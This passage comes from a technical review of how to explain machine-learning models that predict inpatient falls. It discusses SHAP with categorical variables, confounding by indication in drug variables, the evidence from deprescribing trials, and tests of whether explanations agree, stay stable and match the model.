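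An earlier paper, *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün, 2021), has a more realistic comparison, using a random forest trained on four categorical variables from census data. For 10% of 5,000 people, adding up the dummies' Shapley values ranked the variables differently from treating the dummies as a group. For one person, education was important by the first method and unimportant by the second. The comparison used path-dependent TreeSHAP, so some of the difference may come from its approximations.

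*InstaSHAP* (2025) warns that using a single person as the reference group can easily hide interactions between categorical variables. A variable gets no credit when the patient and the reference person have the same value, and while two people rarely have exactly the same albumin level, they often take the same number of drugs. In the example above, a patient who needs transfer help and takes one high-risk drug has a risk of 8%. The reference person also takes one, so the drug contributes nothing and transfer help gets all 6 points. If the reference person took none, the drug would contribute 2 of the 6. A larger reference group reduces this problem.

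### Treating the dummies as one variable

The remedy that Amoukou and colleagues recommend is to treat the dummies as a coalition, a group that the program always changes together. For a group $C$, the Shapley formula becomes

$$\phi_C=\sum_{K\subseteq N\setminus C}\frac{|K|!\,(M-|C|-|K|)!}{(M-|C|+1)!}\,\big[v(K\cup C)-v(K)\big]$$

with the other symbols as before. In the drug example, $M$ is 3 and the group has two members, so both fractions are 1/2 and the result is $\tfrac12(2-2)+\tfrac12(14-8)=3$. Amoukou and colleagues prove that the group's value always equals the value that the original variable would have had without encoding. The program must also treat the group as a single item when it calculates the other variables' contributions, which puts transfer help back at 9.

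The Owen value, which Filom and colleagues recommend, also shows how the total divides among the levels. It uses only the orders in which a variable's dummies are next to each other. In the table of six orders, this excludes the two in which transfer help comes between the drug flags. The remaining four give 9 for transfer help, −1 for "one drug" and +4 for "two or more", so the two drug dummies add up to the correct 3. The −1 is still hard to explain to a nurse, so a ward screen should probably show only the total.

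Existing packages can do this calculation. Amoukou and colleagues published one in Python for tree models. *groupShapley* (2021) proposes the same grouping for one-hot columns and implements it in the R package shapr. The package's main function has an option for specifying groups, but it is off by default (*shapr*, 2025).

Developers can also explain the whole pipeline, from the original variables to the prediction. The program then changes "department" as a single variable, and the model converts it into columns internally. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) recommends this because changing one-hot columns separately can switch on several categories at once. Patel did the same with a random forest that had 106 columns but only 12 original variables. Otherwise, occupation alone would have had 15 contributions. Patel also used real people as the reference group, because an averaged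 person could have a fractional occupation code, which the model would convert to no occupation.

This approach needs a general-purpose program such as KernelSHAP, which took Patel about 2.5 seconds per explanation. That is slow for research on thousands of patients but fast enough for a nurse looking at one. The program may still create impossible patients, such as a man in the gynaecology department.

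### Many levels and rare levels

Impurity scores favour variables with many values, and categorical variables can make this bias much worse. If a tree can sort 20 departments into any two groups, it has 524,287 splits to choose from. One-hot encoding tends to have the opposite effect. Each split can separate only one department from all the others, which helps little if that department has 3% of the patients. The importance of the department variable is also spread over 20 rows of the plot, and perhaps none of them reaches the top ten. Yanagisawa and colleagues tested gynaecology, ophthalmology and cardiology as separate yes/no variables, so their results do not show how well department as a single variable predicts falls.

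Rare levels give unstable contributions. Mordiffi and colleagues started with 1,320 diagnosis columns and 1,202 drug columns for only 1,506 patients, one in six of whom had fallen. Suppose that 100 of the drugs had three users each and none of them affected falling. By chance, about seven would have two or three fallers among their users, at least four times the average rate. A model could learn to associate those drugs with a high risk of falling, but a different sample of patients would probably lead it to pick out different drugs.

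Mordiffi and colleagues cut the list to 92 diagnoses and 216 drugs by importance. They describe doing this before setting aside the test patients, so a diagnosis or drug that looked important by chance could also have looked good in the test. The model's AUROC held up on patients from 2022 and 2023, which suggests that chance explains little of its overall performance, but this doesn't show that the contribution of any single rare drug is reliable.

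Developers usually deal with rare levels by grouping them. ICD-10 diagnosis codes, such as R55 for fainting, are easy to group because they are hierarchical, with shorter codes describing broader categories. Three fall models shorten the codes to different lengths.

| Grouping | Hospital | What would share a column with fainting |
|---|---|---|
| First three characters | Singapore | Nothing else |
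| First two characters | Charité | Fever, headache, enlarged lymph nodes |
| Chapter | Nippon Medical School | All symptoms and abnormal findings, including coughs and abnormal blood tests |

When a column groups several diagnosis codes, its contribution describes the average patient in the group. If 10% of patients who faint fall and 2% of those with a fever do, a group with nine fever patients for every fainting patient has a fall rate of 2.8%. The model would then underestimate the risk after fainting, and the explanation would show a small contribution for something like "general symptoms".

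Broad groups are also hard to interpret. In the study by Nishino and colleagues, 24% of patients had a "nervous system disease", a chapter that includes Parkinson's disease, migraine and carpal tunnel syndrome. A nurse who saw this listed as a reason for an alert would have to open the record to see which condition the patient has. Schulte-Althoff and colleagues grouped procedures as well as diagnoses, which is how "complex treatment" became one of the Charité model's main predictors.

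Grouping categories poorly can make an important variable look unimportant. Hwang and colleagues tested this with a model that predicted whether people in Virginia had public health insurance. They kept the trained model and changed only how the data represented race. Merging White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero, while at least 98% of the explanations still matched the model's classifications. They estimated the importance of race by adding up the importance values of its one-hot columns, so some of the change may come from that shortcut. A hospital that merged neurology with gynaecology to simplify its data could unintentionally hide the effect of department in the same way.

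Developers could instead keep the detailed codes in the model and use the coalition formula to group them only in the explanation. The screen would show one contribution for the whole chapter, and the Owen value could indicate that most of it came from fainting. Grouping the codes this way does not make rare ones more reliable, so very rare codes still need to be merged or left out.

Finally, the codes can change. By the time Mordiffi and colleagues tested their model on the newer patients, the hospital had switched from ICD-10 to SNOMED CT, a more detailed system, so the researchers had to translate the diagnoses back. Not every code has an exact equivalent, and some drug names had changed too. If a code fails to translate, its column stays at 0, as if the patient did not have the illness. The model's recall fell from 80% on the original test patients to 46% on the newer ones, which Mordiffi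 and colleagues think may be partly due to incomplete translation. If the code for fainting failed to translate, a patient who had fainted could get a low predicted risk and an explanation that did not mention fainting, and the nurse would not see on the screen that the code was missing.

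## Drug variables and the step from contribution to cause

As with the walking aid, a sedative's contribution to a high predicted fall risk shows only how the model used that column, not whether the patient would be less likely to fall without the drug. This matters because a drug is one of the few factors in an explanation that a doctor can change the same day, and stopping the sedative can seem the obvious response when it appears near the top of the list.

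### From a ranking to advice

Nishino and colleagues went from contribution to cause in a single paper. They studied 83,917 patients aged 65 or over who had spent at least three days in one of Nippon Medical School's two hospitals included in the study. The outcome was a first fall within 30 days of admission. They used XGBoost to pick 30 variables and trained four models on them. The AUPRC ranged from 0.066 for logistic regression to 0.112 for CatBoost, so even the best of the models being explained predicted falls poorly.

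Albumin, the ability to transfer, neoplasms (tumours, including cancers), hypnotics and sedatives, and diabetes drugs had high SHAP rankings in all four models. Nishino and colleagues call the leading variables "clinically modifiable to varying degrees". For low albumin they suggest nutritional supplements, protein-rich diets and early mobilisation, and for the drugs a medication review, with lower doses or substitutes. They support this advice with studies that link the variables to falls, not with trials in which researchers changed them. They give no advice on neoplasms, presumably because a ward cannot do much about them.

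A supplement could prevent falls by raising albumin only if low albumin itself caused falls and the supplement raised it soon enough. Neither seems likely. The liver makes less albumin during serious illness, so a low level probably marks patients who are weak for other reasons. Albumin also has a half-life of about three weeks, while half the falls in this study had happened by day 9. Better food might still prevent falls by preserving strength, but then albumin would only help choose whom to feed, and its SHAP value would not measure the benefit of feeding them.

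Sedatives are a more plausible cause, but stopping one lowers a patient's risk only if the drug itself causes falls, the patient is actually taking it, and the effects of stopping, which may include a sleepless night, are less risky than the drug. Hospital records are poor evidence for all three conditions.

### The reason for the prescription

One of the Osaka experts suspected confounding by indication in the case of painkillers. An example with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 patients sleep badly. They get up more at night, and 5% of them fall, compared with 2% of the others. Doctors give a sedative to half of the poor sleepers and a tenth of the rest, and the drug has no effect on falls.

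| | Sedative | No sedative |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep badly | 100 of 2,000 fall (5%) | 100 of 2,000 fall (5%) |
| Sleep well | 12 of 600 fall (2%) | 108 of 5,400 fall (2%) |
| All patients | 112 of 2,600 fall (4.3%) | 208 of 7,400 fall (2.8%) |

The odds of falling are about 1.6 times as high with the sedative as without it. A logistic regression with a column for the drug but none for sleep would give the drug a weight of 0.44, and the explanation for every patient taking it would list the drug as a reason for higher risk. The predictions would be sound, because these patients do fall more often. But if doctors stopped all 2,600 prescriptions, 320 patients would still fall. If the model also had an accurate column for sleep, the drug's weight would be zero.

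Few hospitals record patients' sleep accurately. In *Associations between doses of fall-risk-increasing drugs (FRIDs) and falls of hospitalized patients*, Yang, Kor and colleagues (2023) compared 852 patients who fell in a Taiwanese hospital with 3,408 of the same age, sex and ward who did not. Hypnotics or sedatives were prescribed to 14.2% of the fallers and 9.2% of the others (odds ratio 1.64). Nurses had recorded a sleep disorder for only 3.9% of the fallers and 2.0% of the others, so a model trained on these records would probably use the prescription as its main sign of poor sleep.

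Something similar may have happened with diabetes at Nippon Medical School. The only diagnosis column that covers diabetes is "endocrine diseases", which applies to 45% of the patients because it also includes thyroid disease and high cholesterol. The diabetes drug column, at 24%, is much more specific, so part of its contribution probably reflects the disease. *Fall predictors beyond fall risk assessment tool items*, a case-control study of older in-patients, links diabetes to falls and names nerve damage, poor sight and weaker physical performance as likely routes. It is also unclear whether changing treatment would raise or lower the risk. Nishino and colleagues cite evidence that falls are more common when blood glucose is below 70 mg/dL and also when it is above 200, so cutting back a diabetes drug could replace the risk from low glucose with the risk from high glucose.

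Antidepressants raise the same problem. In *Psychiatric disorders, psychotropic medication use and falls among women*, women who had been depressed in the past year fell more often than women who had never been depressed, even after adjustment for medical and lifestyle factors. Larrañaga, Rujas and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting first falls among older adults with chronic conditions and polypharmacy*, found antidepressants among the ten most influential variables in several models of 35,197 people in the Basque Country. They warn that SHAP contributions are not evidence of causal effects, and they interpret another leading variable, having a caregiver, as a sign of frailty. Yet they attribute the contribution of antidepressants to dizziness, sedation and low blood pressure on standing. That may well be right, but it takes medical knowledge to tell whether a variable causes falls or only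 marks people already at risk, because SHAP values do not distinguish the two.

Researchers can test for confounding by adding variables that a model left out. When Yang, Kor and colleagues adjusted for fall history, unsteady gait, dependence, laboratory results and many other variables, the odds ratio dropped from 2.11 to 1.67 for drugs that act on the central nervous system, and from 1.31 to 0.99, essentially no association, for cardiovascular drugs. Nishino and colleagues had no data on fall history or vital signs, so the contributions of their drug variables may partly reflect both.

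Adjustment can also miss confounders. Antipsychotics had the highest unadjusted odds ratio in Taiwan, 3.01, and doctors often prescribe them for delirium, which Yang, Kor and colleagues do not list among the variables they adjusted for. *Falls in hospitalized older adults and the use of fall risk-increasing drugs*, a study of four Colombian hospitals, found that delirium nearly doubled the odds of falling.

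Confounding can also make a drug look protective, as asthma did in a model of pneumonia deaths. In the Taiwanese study, 10.0% of fallers had an NSAID (an anti-inflammatory painkiller such as ibuprofen), against 17.2% of the others. Yang, Kor and colleagues therefore recommend NSAIDs instead of opioids for patients at high risk. But doctors avoid NSAIDs in patients with kidney disease, and chronic kidney disease was more common among the fallers, at 14.0% against 9.3%. In the Colombian hospitals, NSAIDs were associated with more falls, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.60. The same regression gave odds ratios of 0.40 for coronary disease and 0.44 for stroke, although it is implausible that a stroke prevents falls.

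### What the column leaves out

Prescription records do not show whether a patient took the drug. Heo, Seok and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this limitation of the insurance claims they used, which covered more than a million older Koreans, in *Development and validation of a machine learning-based fall-related injury risk prediction model*. Hospitals can have better data because nurses record each dose, but many models do not use those records.

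Nishino and colleagues collected prescriptions from the 60 days before admission, to reduce missing data. A patient who stopped taking sleeping tablets a month before admission may therefore count as a user, while one who first received them on the ward does not. If the explanation lists "hypnotics and sedatives", the nurse may look for a drug the patient is no longer taking.

The timing was different in Taiwan and probably biased the comparison. Yang, Kor and colleagues used prescriptions from the three days before the fall for fallers, and from the last three days before discharge for non-fallers. By then patients are well enough to go home and have often come off strong painkillers and night sedation, so some of the difference between the groups would reflect the stage of the stay. The Korean stroke study had the opposite mismatch, since it used the non-fallers' drug data from the day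 of admission.

A yes/no column also gives half a tablet at bedtime the same value as a large dose in the afternoon. Yang, Kor and colleagues split each drug class at its median dose. Opioids, antipsychotics and antiepileptics were associated with more falls at both levels, while low doses of sedatives were not. They conclude that doctors should prescribe sleeping drugs in lower doses. This is sensible, but patients on low doses may simply have milder insomnia, which could explain the difference.

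### Rare drugs, broad groups and overlapping counts

Developers can give each drug its own column or combine similar drugs. Separate columns can give imprecise estimates. In the Colombian study, SGLT2 inhibitors, a newer class of diabetes drug, had an odds ratio of 4.4 with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 16.7, so the true effect could be small or very large. Putting all diabetes drugs in one column, as Nishino and colleagues did, gives a more stable estimate, but it averages insulin, which can cause dangerously low blood sugar, with drugs that rarely do so on their own. A doctor cannot tell from the column's contribution which of a patient's drugs to review.

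Many models include both individual drugs and a count of drugs. At Nippon Medical School, the count was a "medication score" with a median of 3. Patients averaged only about 1.5 of the six drug groups in the final model, so the score must include other items. A sedative may contribute to a prediction through both its own variable and the score.

The overlap is clearer in the Korean model. Its ten most important variables include the number of medications, the number of drugs that depress the central nervous system, and the use of such a drug after a fracture. Heo and colleagues show the explanation for one injured patient who took 18 medications, two of them depressants, and had a previous fracture. All three variables raised the prediction. If a doctor stopped one depressant, the counts would drop to 17 and 1, but the third variable would not change, because the patient would still be taking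 a depressant. No single bar in the explanation shows how stopping the drug would change the prediction. To calculate that, a program would have to change every affected variable together and run the model again.

Heo and colleagues found that bisphosphonates, which doctors prescribe to strengthen bones, seemed to raise the risk of injury, but they attribute this to the osteoporosis that the drugs treat. A doctor who read the plot as showing cause might stop a drug that protects against fractures.

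### What happened when doctors withdrew the drugs

Doctors call the suspect medicines fall-risk-increasing drugs. *EuGMS Task and Finish group on Fall-Risk-Increasing Drugs (FRIDs)*, a position paper from European geriatricians, lists consistent associations with falls for antidepressants, antipsychotics, benzodiazepines, loop diuretics, antiepileptics and opioids. In the group's meta-analysis of psychotropic drugs, the adjusted pooled odds ratios were 1.57 for antidepressants, 1.54 for antipsychotics and 1.42 for benzodiazepines. SHAP rankings broadly agree with this list, but both come from records of what doctors chose to prescribe. They therefore have the same confounding, and their agreement adds little evidence about cause.

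Randomised trials can separate the effect of a drug from the effect of the reason for prescribing it. *Interventions for preventing falls in older people in hospitals* (McLennan, Dyer and colleagues, 2026) is a Cochrane review of 55 hospital trials, a few of which tested medication optimisation, meaning efforts to improve prescribing. *Deprescribing fall-risk increasing drugs (FRIDs) for the prevention of falls* (Lee, Negm and colleagues, 2021) combined five trials of withdrawing these drugs from people aged 65 or over. *Evaluating the impact of medication review and deprescribing on prescribing appropriateness* covers long-term care homes. *Impact of Deprescribing Among Older Adults in Primary Care Settings* (Christopher, KC and colleagues, 2026) pooled two trials that reported falls. *Reducing Central Nervous System–Active Medications to Prevent Falls and Injuries* (Phelan, Williamson and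 colleagues, 2024) reports a large trial in American clinics. In the table, a figure below 1 means fewer falls with the intervention.

| Source | Setting and outcome | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| McLennan and colleagues | Hospital, rate of falls | 1.71 | 0.95 to 3.07 |
| McLennan and colleagues | Hospital, risk of falling | 0.94 | 0.46 to 1.90 |
| Lee and colleagues | People aged 65 or over, rate of falls | 0.98 | 0.63 to 1.51 |
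| *Evaluating the impact of medication review and deprescribing on prescribing appropriateness* | Care homes, risk of falling at 3 to 6 months | 1.02 | 0.85 to 1.23 |
| Phelan and colleagues | Clinics, first medically treated fall | 1.11 | 0.94 to 1.31 |
| Christopher and colleagues | Primary care, odds of falling | 0.67 | 0.46 to 0.98 |

Only the last row shows a clear benefit, and its interval barely excludes no effect. *Medication reviews and deprescribing as a single intervention in falls prevention* (2022) reports a risk ratio of 0.50 for falling during a hospital stay, but the interval runs from 0.07 to 3.50, so the data are compatible with either a large reduction or a large increase in risk. *Use of Fall Risk-Increasing Drugs Around a Fall-Related Injury in Older Adults* covers three trials in people admitted to hospital for a fall, which found no reduction.

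These results do not prove that the drugs are harmless. If benzodiazepines really multiply the odds of falling by 1.42, stopping one would cut a patient's odds by about 30%. The interval from Lee and colleagues is compatible with that, since it allows for a 37% drop in the rate of falls. The evidence from the hospital trials is weaker still, and McLennan and colleagues rate it as very low certainty.

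Many trials also changed prescribing very little. Phelan and colleagues randomised 18 clinics with 2,367 patients who took opioids, sedatives or similar drugs. Half of the clinics posted leaflets to patients and gave their doctors advice on safer alternatives. Six months later, 12% of these patients had stopped the first drug they had a leaflet about, against 9% in the other clinics. Even if stopping cut a person's falls by 30%, three more patients in every hundred stopping would reduce the group's falls by only about 1%, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a 20% reduction. Only tricyclic antidepressants showed a clear difference, with 23% stopping against 13%. The trial is good evidence that leaflets and messages of this kind do not prevent falls, but it is a poor test of whether the drugs cause them.

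A hospital that hopes to prevent falls by listing drugs on a screen may be disappointed, because a listed contribution is only a prompt to the doctor. *Fall-risk-increasing drug use in older community-dwelling adults* found that the proportion of patients prescribed such drugs did not drop even after they were hospitalised for a fall. Patients may need the drugs, and withdrawal has its own risks. In the trial by Phelan and colleagues, possible withdrawal reactions occurred in 10 of 914 people in the intervention group who took opioids or benzodiazepines, and in 4 of 1,032 in the other group.

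*European position paper on polypharmacy and fall-risk-increasing drugs recommendations* supports medication review as one part of a wider prevention programme. A sedative's contribution to the prediction can therefore reasonably prompt a doctor to check whether the patient still needs the drug, and there are also good reasons to do this apart from falls. But the trials do not support telling the patient that stopping the drug will remove its share of the predicted risk.

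McLennan and colleagues found better evidence for tailored education of staff, patients and families (rate ratio 0.73, interval 0.56 to 0.94) and for changes in how a hospital organises care (rate ratio 0.45, interval 0.27 to 0.74). The Nippon Medical School models include neither as a variable, so explanations of their predictions could not include them.

### The trip to the toilet

The most useful finding in the paper by Nishino and colleagues came from incident reports, not from SHAP. They read the reports for 435 falls among their test patients and found that an urge to use the toilet triggered 214 of them (49%). In a more detailed analysis they counted 217 such falls, of which 61% happened on the way to the toilet, 24% inside it and 15% on the way back. These falls peaked between 4 and 6 in the morning, while the others were spread more widely over the day and more common in the afternoon.

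None of the 30 variables records how often a patient needs the toilet or gets up at night. The models use only what staff knew at admission, and SHAP can divide a prediction only among the variables in the model. It therefore probably attributes some of the risk from toilet trips to other variables, such as needing help with transfers or taking a sedative. A patient who needs help with transfers is in most danger when getting up alone, and a sedative adds the most risk for someone who has to walk while it is still working.

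Toilet trips also triggered 39 of the 91 falls among patients whose predicted risk was below 2%. Those patients would get no alert and probably no explanation, but a nurse who offered help before dawn might have reached some of them.

The incident reports do not settle the causal question either, because nobody counted the trips that ended safely. Going to the toilet may be the main reason in-patients leave their beds, in which case half of the falls would happen on these trips even if the trips were no more dangerous than other walks. The reports do give a time, a place and an activity that staff could change, and a hospital could test regular help with toileting in a trial.

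### Studying the cause directly

When a trial is impractical, researchers can try to imitate one with existing records, an approach called target trial emulation. They might take every patient who used a sedative at home and follow them from the first evening in hospital, comparing those whose doctors continued the drug with those whose doctors stopped it. Following everyone from the same point avoids the mismatch in the Taiwanese data. They would then adjust for whatever influenced the doctor's decision, such as poor sleep, confusion or an earlier fall. In the invented example, adjusting means comparing users with non-users separately among good and poor sleepers, which correctly shows no effect.

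A prediction model can include any variable that improves its predictions, but researchers who want to estimate a drug's total effect must leave out the drug's consequences. Yang, Kor and colleagues adjusted for blood pressure in the 24 hours before the fall. If a blood pressure drug makes people fall by lowering their pressure too far, this adjustment removes part of the effect they wanted to measure, so the 0.99 for cardiovascular drugs may understate their risk. SHAP has a similar problem because it divides the credit between the drug and the low blood pressure when a model contains both.

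Emulation still fails if the record does not contain the doctor's reasons for prescribing. Comparing two drugs for insomnia helps, since both groups then sleep badly, but a doctor may still choose the milder one for the frailer patient. Randomising removes the problem but requires a large trial. If 4% of sedative users fall and stopping the drug would cut that by 30%, a trial needs about 3,600 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if everyone in the withdrawal group really stops. The hospital trials of medication optimisation that McLennan and colleagues could pool had about 2,100 patients in total for the rate of falls and 2,300 for the risk of falling.

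## Whether explanations agree, stay stable and match the model

A doctor may accept that a sedative's contribution to a prediction does not show that the sedative causes falls, and still want to know whether it describes the model correctly. Researchers test agreement by explaining the same prediction with two methods and comparing the results. They test stability by changing something that should hardly matter, such as the random seed, the training sample or a small detail of the record, and checking whether the explanation changes. They test faithfulness by changing the variables at the top of the list and checking whether the prediction changes as the explanation implies. Only the faithfulness test compares the explanation with the model. Two methods can agree because they share a flaw, and a method that listed age first for every patient would pass any stability test.

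Few clinical studies run these tests. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a review of 62 studies, found that 16 measured faithfulness and 10 checked whether explanations stayed the same for similar inputs.

### Agreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 21 had often seen two methods explain the same prediction differently. When comparing explanations, the interviewees cared about which variables ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. Nearly all of them ignored the numbers themselves, because a LIME coefficient and a SHAP value measure different things.

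Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. Suppose two methods give these top three reasons for the same patient:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transfer help (raises risk) | Transfer help (raises risk) |
| 2 | Sedative (raises risk) | Low albumin (raises risk) |
| 3 | Age over 80 (raises risk) | Sedative (lowers risk) |

Two of the three variables appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only one of them, transfer help, has the same direction in both, so sign agreement is 1/3. Rank agreement, the share of variables in the same position, is also 1/3. Rank correlation compares the order of variables in two longer lists and runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (reversed).

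Two explanation methods can share many of their top variables by chance. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five variables, but their main dataset describes criminal defendants with only seven. Two lists of five drawn at random from seven variables have 71% of their entries in common on average. With the 30 variables of the Nippon Medical School fall models, the figure would be 17%. So it means little that the six methods they compared did somewhat better on overlap than on stricter measures. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for some defendants. Disagreement was worse in a credit dataset with 20 variables, and in both datasets it was at least as bad for a neural network as for logistic regression.

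They also showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

None of those datasets came from a hospital. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* covers 353,680 health records and compares SHAP, LIME and permutation importance. The highest rank correlation between any two methods was 0.11, so their rankings of the variables were almost unrelated. But there was little reason to expect SHAP and permutation importance to agree, because SHAP divides each prediction among the variables, while permutation importance measures how much accuracy falls when a variable's values are shuffled.

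Sarpong and Commey argue that such comparisons reveal little about either method unless both calculate the same quantity. They propose checking first that both methods explain the same output, with variables at the same level of detail, and then that both fill in unknown values the same way. For example, one program might explain a fall model's log-odds with department as a single variable, while another explains the probability with 20 department columns. If the settings match and the order of the variables still changes from run to run, the method itself is unstable.

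### Reruns, retraining and small changes in the patient

LIME can rank the variables differently each time it runs on the same patient, because it draws a new random set of altered copies of the patient's record. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* warns that this variation gets worse when one class is rare, as fallers are. Developers can reduce it by drawing more copies.

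Instability from retraining is harder to deal with. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found unstable importance rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. The usual cause is correlated variables, which also make regression coefficients unstable. Suppose two models predict falls equally well, but one relies more on "needs help to stand" and the other on "needs help to use the toilet". If developers replace one model with the other, a correct ranking has to change. A ranking that stays the same must either be wrong about one of the models or list the two variables as tied. Caraker and colleagues proved that no ranking can avoid all three outcomes.

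How much correlated variables distort importance scores depends on the type of model. In gradient boosting, the variable that the first tree happens to pick gets most of the importance. By one formula, when two equally useful variables have a correlation of 0.8, the one picked first gets up to 2.8 times the importance of the other. LASSO can give one variable all the importance and the other none, while a random forest divides it more evenly.

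They suggest training at least five models with different seeds and testing each pair of variables. If the average gap in importance is 0.2 percentage points and its standard deviation across the five models is 0.5, the standard error is 0.22. The gap is less than 1.96 standard errors, so the developers should report a tie. Averaging over more models can separate close pairs, and the number needed is

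$$M=2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the true gap and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. In this example it comes to 17 models. (The 2.71 is 1.645 squared, which leaves about a 5% chance that the average puts the pair in the wrong order.)

If an explanation swapped one kind of help for another, it would matter little to a nurse, who would probably offer the same assistance either way. Swapping "takes a sedative" and "sleeps badly" would matter more, because only the sedative suggests reviewing a prescription.

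The last kind of stability concerns the patient. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a system that turns SHAP values into written explanations, measures it by making small changes $\delta$ to the patient's data $x$ and recording the largest resulting change in the list of contributions $\Phi$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\ \|\Phi(f,x+\delta)-\Phi(f,x)\|_2$$

Here $f$ is the model and $r$ limits the size of the changes. Suppose transfer help, a sedative and albumin contribute 7, 4 and 1 points to a patient's predicted risk. After a tiny drop in albumin, they contribute 7, 1 and 5. The prediction has risen by only one point, but the distance between the two lists is $\sqrt{0^2+3^2+4^2}=5$ points, and the second reason on the screen has changed from the sedative to albumin.

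Such a jump may come from the model itself. Contributions have to add up to the prediction, so if a tree has a sharp cut-off at a certain albumin level, the contributions must jump there along with the prediction. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), one heart disease model gives age a positive SHAP value for some patients and a negative one for similar patients of nearly the same age.

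### Changing the variables and watching the prediction

The example patient from the SHAP section, with a 15% risk, shows how a faithfulness test works. Treating transfer help as unknown lowers the prediction by 11 points. Doing the same for the sedative lowers it by 7, and for age by 3. The SHAP values rank the three variables in the same order.

Researchers usually remove a group of variables at once. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction after removing the variables ranked highest in the explanation, and should be large. Sufficiency is the drop after removing all the others, and should be small. If the explanation includes only transfer help, comprehensiveness is 11 points. The model predicts 6% from transfer help alone, so sufficiency is 9 points, and that variable does not account for the prediction by itself.

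In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on hospital records. They trained three neural networks on each of three tasks: predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. They explained the predictions for about 1,000 randomly chosen cases and multiplied comprehensiveness by one minus sufficiency to get a single score.

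| Method | Beat randomly chosen variables | Beat SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 | – |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

Integrated Gradients adds up how the prediction responds as the patient's values move gradually from a reference point to their real levels. It needs a model that responds smoothly, so it does not suit the tree models used in most fall studies. LIME used only 200 altered copies of each case, which may be part of the reason it did worse than chance three times. The SHAP result is partly reassuring because its top variables did matter to the model. However, the score does not test whether the size of each contribution is right, and removing variables, like shuffling them, can create combinations of values that no real patient could have.

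Fan and colleagues also advise against SHAP because it is slow, estimating that it would take 300 hours to explain 137,778 predictions. That is about eight seconds per prediction, which a nurse looking at one patient could accept.

A plot of one variable's SHAP values across patients can mislead a doctor about whether increasing that variable raises the predicted risk. In another heart disease model from the paper on explanation cards, the SHAP values for age rose steadily with age among similar patients, but increasing one patient's age and changing nothing else lowered that patient's predicted risk. The contributions of other variables, such as chest pain during exercise, can also change with age, and a plot for age alone leaves them out.

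### What the impossibility proofs rule out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether SHAP can show how the model's prediction would change if one variable changed. Their proof covers any method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the contributions add up as SHAP values do. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate pieces, one per variable, each variable's contribution depends only on its own piece.

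A SHAP value does not show how a patient's predicted risk would change if a variable changed slightly. In a model with one variable, blood pressure, SHAP assigns blood pressure the whole difference between the patient's predicted risk and the average prediction. If both are 5%, the SHAP value is zero, whether the predicted risk at that point rises steeply with blood pressure, falls steeply or stays flat. Two models can also make identical predictions for everyone with blood pressure close to this patient's and still give different SHAP values, because their predictions differ for other people who count towards the average.

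Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this happens for any patient and any continuous variable if the model is flexible enough. No rule for inferring the model's local behaviour from the SHAP value is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss, because some pair of models will make it fail. The result does not apply to linear models. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives constructed examples of a related failure, in which the variable that matters to a prediction has a SHAP value of zero and the other variables have nonzero values.

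These are worst cases, and explanations of a particular fall model may be much more accurate. To test models trained in the ordinary way, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, none of them hospital records. They changed one variable at a time by up to a tenth of its range. In almost every experiment, SHAP was about as accurate as guessing in showing whether raising the variable would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to it. LIME and simple gradients, which use only the model's behaviour close to the case, sometimes did much better on tabular data.

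The first of those tests is harsher than it looks because it treats a large positive SHAP value as a sign that increasing the variable would increase the output. Even for a linear model, that is wrong whenever the patient is below average on that variable. For example, low albumin can have a positive contribution because more albumin would lower the predicted risk. A doctor who sees both the low value and the positive bar would probably guess the right direction. The experiment therefore shows that the bar alone is a poor guide, but it doesn't show how well people do when they see the bar and the value together.

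Fall records are also largely made up of yes/no items, which the theorem does not cover. SHAP values for these items can still mislead when variables interact. Suppose that, in some model, a sedative adds 6 points of risk for patients who walk unaided but subtracts 1 point for those who need help, perhaps because they stay in bed. One patient in five needs help and, independently, one in five takes a sedative. For a patient with both, marginal SHAP gives the sedative +1.44 points, even though deleting it from the record would raise the predicted risk by 1 point.

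*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the answer depends on how complex the model can be. If the model could be any decision tree, SHAP values give no information about its behaviour, but they become informative if the tree's depth is limited. Most boosted models for predicting falls add up many shallow trees, so they lie between these two cases.

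### A narrower question

Defenders of SHAP can accept all of this, because SHAP has the narrower task of dividing a prediction among the variables, and it does that correctly. Caraker and colleagues say that their theorem is not a criticism of SHAP, which computes the right values for each model it is given. In an additive model, where each variable has its own separate effect, a variable's SHAP values show exactly how the prediction changes with it.

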